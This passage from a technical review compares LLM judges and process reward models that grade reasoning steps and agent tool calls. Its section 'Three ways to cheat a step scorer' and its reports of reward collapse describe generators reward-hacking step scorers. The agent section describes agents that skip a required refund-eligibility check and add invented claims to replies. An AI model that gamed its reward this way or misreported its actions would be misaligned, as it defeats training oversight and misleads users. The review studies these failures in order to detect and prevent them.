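Both outside judges gave the model lower ratings when it was trained on one judge's ratings of these qualities than when training ignored the qualities. Kim and colleagues noticed that the model had started writing as if it were thinking out loud. They suspect that GPT-4o-mini scored this exploratory, self-questioning style as if it were careful reasoning. Using the judge also made training take about 25% longer.

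These results come from one small judge grading one generator. The fixed format probably helped the third row, since a tidy list of moves and numbers is easy to rate as clear. The drop from the first row to the second is harder to dismiss. The results don't show that a stronger judge, or one that labels individual steps, would teach the same habit.

### Giving the judge a reference solution

In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images, to reason in short notes. They gave the judge an easier task, which was to compare Qwen's reasoning on each problem with a reference solution that GPT-5.1 had already written and checked against the known answer. The judge counted how many of the reference steps Qwen had reproduced, and how many of those relied on invented values or unsupported claims.

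A right answer earned 0.9, and a wrong answer earned 0.8 times the share of reference steps it reproduced. Unsupported steps could cut either amount by up to half, and useful extra steps earned small bonuses. For example, a wrong solution that reproduced four of five reference steps, one of them unsupported, would earn 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.56 before bonuses.

Xu and colleagues repeated the training with different judges and kept everything else the same.

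| Judge | Average accuracy | Average tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 64.5 | 160 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 449 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 378 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.5 | 244 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.2 | 207 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5 | 260 |

With the 14B judge, the generator scored within a point of its result with the 235B judge, which is almost seventeen times as large. With the 8B judge, it did slightly worse than with no judge. The small judges may have been less useful because they rewarded padding. The reward included a bonus for steps that helped, and a judge that can't tell a useful step from a redundant one will give the bonus to redundant steps too. Solutions were more than twice as long under the 8B judge as under the 235B judge.

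Comparing a solution with a reference is much easier than finding an error unaided, so these results don't show that a 14B model could grade steps for training without a reference. Using references also gives up the main labor saving of a prompted judge, because a person or a stronger model has to write and check them first.

### Training a PRM on the judge's votes

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a prompted judge only before the reinforcement learning began. Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times without an answer key, and a program took the majority label for each step. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 written checks that matched the majority. The majority labels agreed with the team's own hand labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

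One PRM was trained to output only labels, and another to explain each label before giving it. Each was then used as the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Reward | ProcessBench score of the PRM | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 34.5 |
| Answer key | | 43.9 |
| PRM, labels only | 67.5 | 44.1 |
| PRM, explanations and labels | 65.7 | 47.4 |

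The PRM with the lower ProcessBench score worked better as a reward, leading on all six sets. It also worked better than the answer key, which is surprising because the answer key is almost always right about final answers. A PRM can withhold reward from a lucky guess, which may explain some of the gain. Two of the sets have 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score on either set by 3.3 points.

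Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward with no PRM. The generator wrote 16 solutions, and those with the most common answer got the reward. The reward tracked the answer key for a while but collapsed after 150 updates, because the generator had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. They conclude that scaled-up inference is good for making training data but unstable as a direct reward.

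The experiment doesn't support that conclusion for prompted judges. The reward that failed measured agreement among the generator's own answers, which the generator can increase just by repeating itself. The experiment didn't test a reward based on sixteen verdicts from a separate judge. That reward would take a lot of compute, because with 16 verdicts per solution, a group of 16 solutions would need 256 written checks.

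### Three ways to cheat a step scorer

The PRM trained on the judge's votes was a stable reward only after the team had closed several loopholes, which the generator found quickly.

**Adding a second problem.** At first the generator could write anything after its answer, and it learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. Both PRMs graded the appended problem and passed the response, so the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The team fixed this by giving no reward to any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

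**Splitting steps.** One version of the reward combined the share of steps marked correct with the verdict on the whole solution:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

A failed solution with four correct steps out of five receives a reward of 0.32. If the generator splits the easy arithmetic into more steps, so that 19 out of 20 are correct, the same solution receives 0.38. In one published example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between updates 80 and 270.

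**Merging steps.** Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Each of five correct steps then earned 0.2, while a solution written as one step earned 1. The generator began to put everything in a single step.

The first loophole would probably work on a prompted judge too, since it depends much more on how a reader takes in a long response than on how the PRM was trained. The other two come from the formula, so a perfect judge wouldn't prevent the second and might not prevent the third. PURE, the reinforcement learning method Gadetsky and colleagues use, avoids the gain from splitting by crediting a solution with roughly its lowest step score, which extra correct steps can't raise.

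### An accurate PRM that failed as a reward

Even with that protection, a PRM trained on human labels failed in one of the most direct comparisons available. Gadetsky and colleagues trained this PRM and uPRM, which learned without labels, from the same model and on the same solutions. They used each PRM as the only reward for three generators. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems, with an answer key for comparison.

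| Generator | Answer key | Human-label PRM | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, before collapse | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed | 48.6, before collapse |

With the human-label PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit the reward in fewer than 50 iterations, while the 1.5B model took several hundred. With uPRM, both maths models finished training with no sign of reward hacking. But Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited uPRM too, so uPRM is more robust to reward hacking but does not rule it out.

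Gadetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmark accuracy is an incomplete guide to usefulness. They haven't established why uPRM holds up better. The comparison suggests that average accuracy on other models' solutions reveals little about the few inputs that a scorer gets badly wrong, which are the inputs a generator will find. It covers only one pair of PRMs, however, and doesn't suggest that less accurate scorers are generally safer.

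The figures marked "before collapse" also overstate the results a developer would get in practice. They come from the last model saved before the hacking began, and picking that model requires detecting when the hacking started. A developer who chose a step scorer because no answer key existed would have to do this by reading the solutions or testing on a separate labelled set.

### Separating the judge's effect from the rest

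Final accuracy depends on the scorer, but also on the generator, the number of candidates, the reward formula and the format rules. A comparison isolates the scorer's effect only if nothing else changes, as in the best-of-8 test and the swap of judges by Xu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' comparison is less controlled, because the program that checked claims also needed its own format.

The 47.4 that Rahman and colleagues report came from a reward that used only the PRM's verdict on the whole solution, so it isn't evidence that the step labels were good. Using the labels to decide which steps deserved credit raised accuracy from 41.1 to 44.0 on a separate average over three sets, but the generator again split its steps unless the reward penalized splitting.

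Final-answer accuracy can also miss improvements in the reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' test on GSM8K, checking the arithmetic during training raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 76.0% to 76.3%.

A more direct check for reward hacking is to rescore the same solutions with a judge not used in training. Xu and colleagues did this with solutions to 1,000 training problems, saved at the start, middle and end of training. The average reward rose from 0.60 to 0.92 with Qwen3-235B, the judge used in training, from 0.60 to 0.87 with GPT-5.5, and from 0.62 to 0.89 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

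Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that the reward doesn't depend on the choice of judge, and about 85% of the improvement does appear in the outside judges' scores. The remaining 15% may come from the generator learning to produce what Qwen in particular scores highly, or Qwen may simply give good solutions higher scores than the other judges do. The gap between Qwen and GPT-5.5 was 0.002 at the start, 0.045 halfway through and 0.053 at the end, so most of it opened in the first 100 updates. Part of the reward depends on the final answer, which judges are likely to score similarly, so their scores for the steps probably differed more than these totals do.

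## Grading the steps of agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a shop's refund system. A step is usually one message from the model, which may contain a tool call with its arguments, a reply to the user, or both. After a tool call, the model reads the output before it takes the next step.

Grading an agent's step differs from grading a line of a proof, which a reader can check from the page and whose correctness doesn't depend on what comes later. An agent's step may delete a file or send an email, which the agent can't always undo. A step can also be harmless but wasteful, or reasonable at the time but wrong given what the user says next. The judge reads a record of the run, not the database or the file system, so it can't always tell whether a tool call did what the agent reports.

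*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels to allow for this. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because it breaks a policy or repeats a failed action without changing anything. A reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a sensible link that turns out to be dead, gets 0. The prompt requires the judge to use only what the agent could have known at that point. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

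In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tell their judges to report an error whenever a step is inefficient or unnecessary. A redundant lookup therefore counts as an error, though it might get 0 from Fan and colleagues.

### A refund without the eligibility check

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount and then reply. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an $80 order (the amounts here are invented), and the agent does the following:

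1. It verifies the customer.
2. It looks up the order, which belongs to this customer and cost $80.
3. It reads the policy for the item.
4. It refunds $80.
5. It tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

The refund call in step 4 is for the right order, its amount matches the lookup, and the payment system accepts it. But the agent never confirmed eligibility, which the procedure requires before issuing a refund. If the order qualifies for a full refund, the customer gets the right amount and the same reply as in a correct run, but if the policy sets a $12 restocking fee, the call refunds $12 too much. To catch the fault, a judge has to compare the procedure with the earlier calls and notice that one is missing. Prompted judges also tend to miss this kind of omission in mathematics.

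Mohammadi planted six types of fault in correct runs, 50 of each, and mixed them with 100 clean runs. Four of the types, including the skipped check, left the final reply unchanged. When Qwen2.5-14B saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial success, but the judge's input was identical to that of the clean run, so it couldn't have detected anything. Mohammadi therefore reports

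paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

On these four types, the reply-only judge scored 0. With a newer version of the software that runs the model, the same prompt flagged only 20% to 26% of the faulty runs and still scored 0.

When the same model saw the whole run and was told to check each step, it scored 1 on these types, flagging all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. A separate test varied what the judge saw and what it was asked to do. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it scored 0.69. It still caught every case in which the agent skipped the check or refunded the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

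The judge that checked every step still missed most of the invented statements in the agent's replies. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added one of four invented sentences to its reply, such as a claim that it had also cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged one of these sentences, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs that included it, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its critique and accepted it.

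The smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs. On ProcessBench, it had likewise rejected nearly all the sound grade-school solutions.

The 14B judge's perfect score on faults that leave the reply unchanged is weak evidence of how well it would detect an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi had the same 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 of them faulty. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the other 47. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. It could detect these faults because in all 13 runs the agent had stopped too early, which changes the reply. The sample is small, and the checker can't detect two of the six fault types.

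### Grading each call before its consequences are known

A judge meant to stop a harmful tool call has to decide before anyone knows the result. Pisupati and colleagues tested this setting on customer-service and data-analysis tasks. For each call to the agent's model, the judge saw the conversation so far, the available tools and the agent's new output. Three data scientists, who could see the whole run, then reviewed the 1,131 steps the judges flagged.

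| Judge | Steps flagged | Right step, sound critique (%) | Right step, poor critique (%) | Unfounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, high thinking | 430 | 58 | 26 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low thinking | 453 | 35 | 24 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 248 | 60 | 27 | 13 |

The annotators therefore agreed with the two better judges on the location of an error about 85% of the time, and on both location and explanation about 60% of the time. The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for its strongest judge, 88% and 65%. A developer using the critiques to debug an agent would get a wrong or inadequate explanation of a faulty step for roughly a quarter of the flags.

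Longer thinking helped here, as it did on olympiad proofs. With thinking set to high, gpt-oss-120B raised 68 unfounded flags instead of 187 and correctly flagged 362 steps instead of 266. Qwen3-235B had the smallest share of unfounded flags but correctly flagged only 216 steps.

Because the annotators reviewed only flagged steps, these results don't show how many errors were missed by every judge. The annotators also knew what happened after each step, so they may have rejected some objections that were reasonable at the time.

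### Specialised training or a larger model

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) compares prompted models with trained PRMs on an easier task. The judge sees the history and two possible next actions and picks the correct one, so guessing scores 50%. In one case, the user wants to copy some files to a backup folder. One action copies them immediately using file paths, and the other changes to the right folder first. The second action is correct because this copy tool works only within the current folder.

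The cases come from four existing tests of tool use. The team trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox, and used GTA and ToolTalk only for testing. They trained ToolPRM-Base to output the right choice, ToolPRM-CoT to write a short explanation first, and ToolPRM-GRPO with reinforcement learning. The middle columns of the table show averages of the published accuracies.

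| Judge | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4 | 50.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0 | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.1 | 67.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.7 | 77.4 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.6 | 67.7 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 88.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 92.3 | 75.1 |
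| ToolPRM-Base (4B) | 62.7 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT (4B) | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO (4B) | 78.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 |

Larger models did better overall within both open families. Four PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing, so their training didn't carry over to tool use.

ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest overall score, but its lead comes entirely from the two sources it trained on. On GTA and ToolTalk, which it did not train on, it scored 14 points higher than the untrained 4B model and roughly matched Qwen3-14B, while the three commercial models scored between 85% and 92%. ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-CoT scored lower on GTA and ToolTalk than the same model without training. Specialised training therefore matters more than size when the set of tools is fixed and labelled examples are available. For unfamiliar tools, prompting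 a strong general model works better.

The BFCL results also warrant caution. All ten prompted models scored below 50% on BFCL, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only 49 of 111 cases. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that had checked the benchmark's labels. They may have agreed too readily when asked whether the labelled action was better. If so, ToolPRM-GRPO's 86.4% score on BFCL may come partly from learning how the labels were made.

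Scores on this test seem to predict how much a judge helps an agent. When Li and colleagues had judges choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, the higher-scoring judges improved the agent's performance more, and those that scored below 50% often made it worse.

### Old weaknesses and a new one

Fan and colleagues tested 20 prompted judges on 8,509 human-labelled steps from 1,000 runs. The table shows plain accuracy for five of them.

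| Judge | Step labels (%) | First error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

The published step counts imply that marking every step +1 would get about 63% of the labels right. Eight of the eleven open models scored lower.

Several problems seen in grading mathematics also appear in grading agents. Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both passed too many steps, Qwen more so. Locating the first error was harder than labelling steps. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points for locating the first error and by 4 to 13 points for labelling steps.

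Neutral steps are the new difficulty, and both models often marked them as correct. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of such a step may become clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use a document it retrieved.

How the prompt treats steps after an error also affects how useful the grades are. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on chose among eight runs for each task from GAIA, a test of web research. It picked a successful run for 64.2% of the tasks when its prompt carried errors forward, and for 50.9% when it graded each step independently. With thinking off, it did slightly better with independent grades (52.8% against 49.1%), so carrying errors forward may help only if the judge is good at tracing an error's consequences.

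### Finding the step that broke a run

When a run fails, a developer wants to know which step caused the failure. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 126 failed runs from Who&When, a collection in which people marked one decisive mistake per run. GPT-5.5 identified the marked step in 45.2% of the runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests.

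Missing information may explain some of the failures. Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, found gains of up to 76.5% when judges could read the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

A judge trained on planted errors can score much higher by learning to spot a side effect of the planting instead of the error itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, each with one planted error. In nearly all of them, the planting method had left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Judges fine-tuned on these runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 56% to 59% for three prompted judges. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The fine-tuned judges had learned to look for the place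 where the reasoning stopped, and they lost between 31 and 99 points. The two prompted judges that were retested lost 4 and 9.

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step that contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For example, one specialist might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Some of the answers counted as wrong on Who&When are therefore probably steps that another expert would have chosen.

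In and colleagues conclude that the earlier poor results came from the benchmarks, not the models. Their figures only partly support this. They compared each model's ranking of suspect steps with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs that averaged 8 steps, but 0.44 on runs that averaged 33. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13, respectively.

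Human agreement is much higher when the question is narrower. Two annotators in Fan and colleagues' study gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, although both could see labels suggested by three models. A second group without those suggestions matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps. Pisupati and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their annotators only had to review objections, not find errors themselves.

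Detailed criteria for each task help both people and models grade steps. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 agent turns using the same task-specific criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.874 among the experts and 0.851 between the model and the experts' average. These two figures are not directly comparable, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores. Someone also had to write the criteria for every task.
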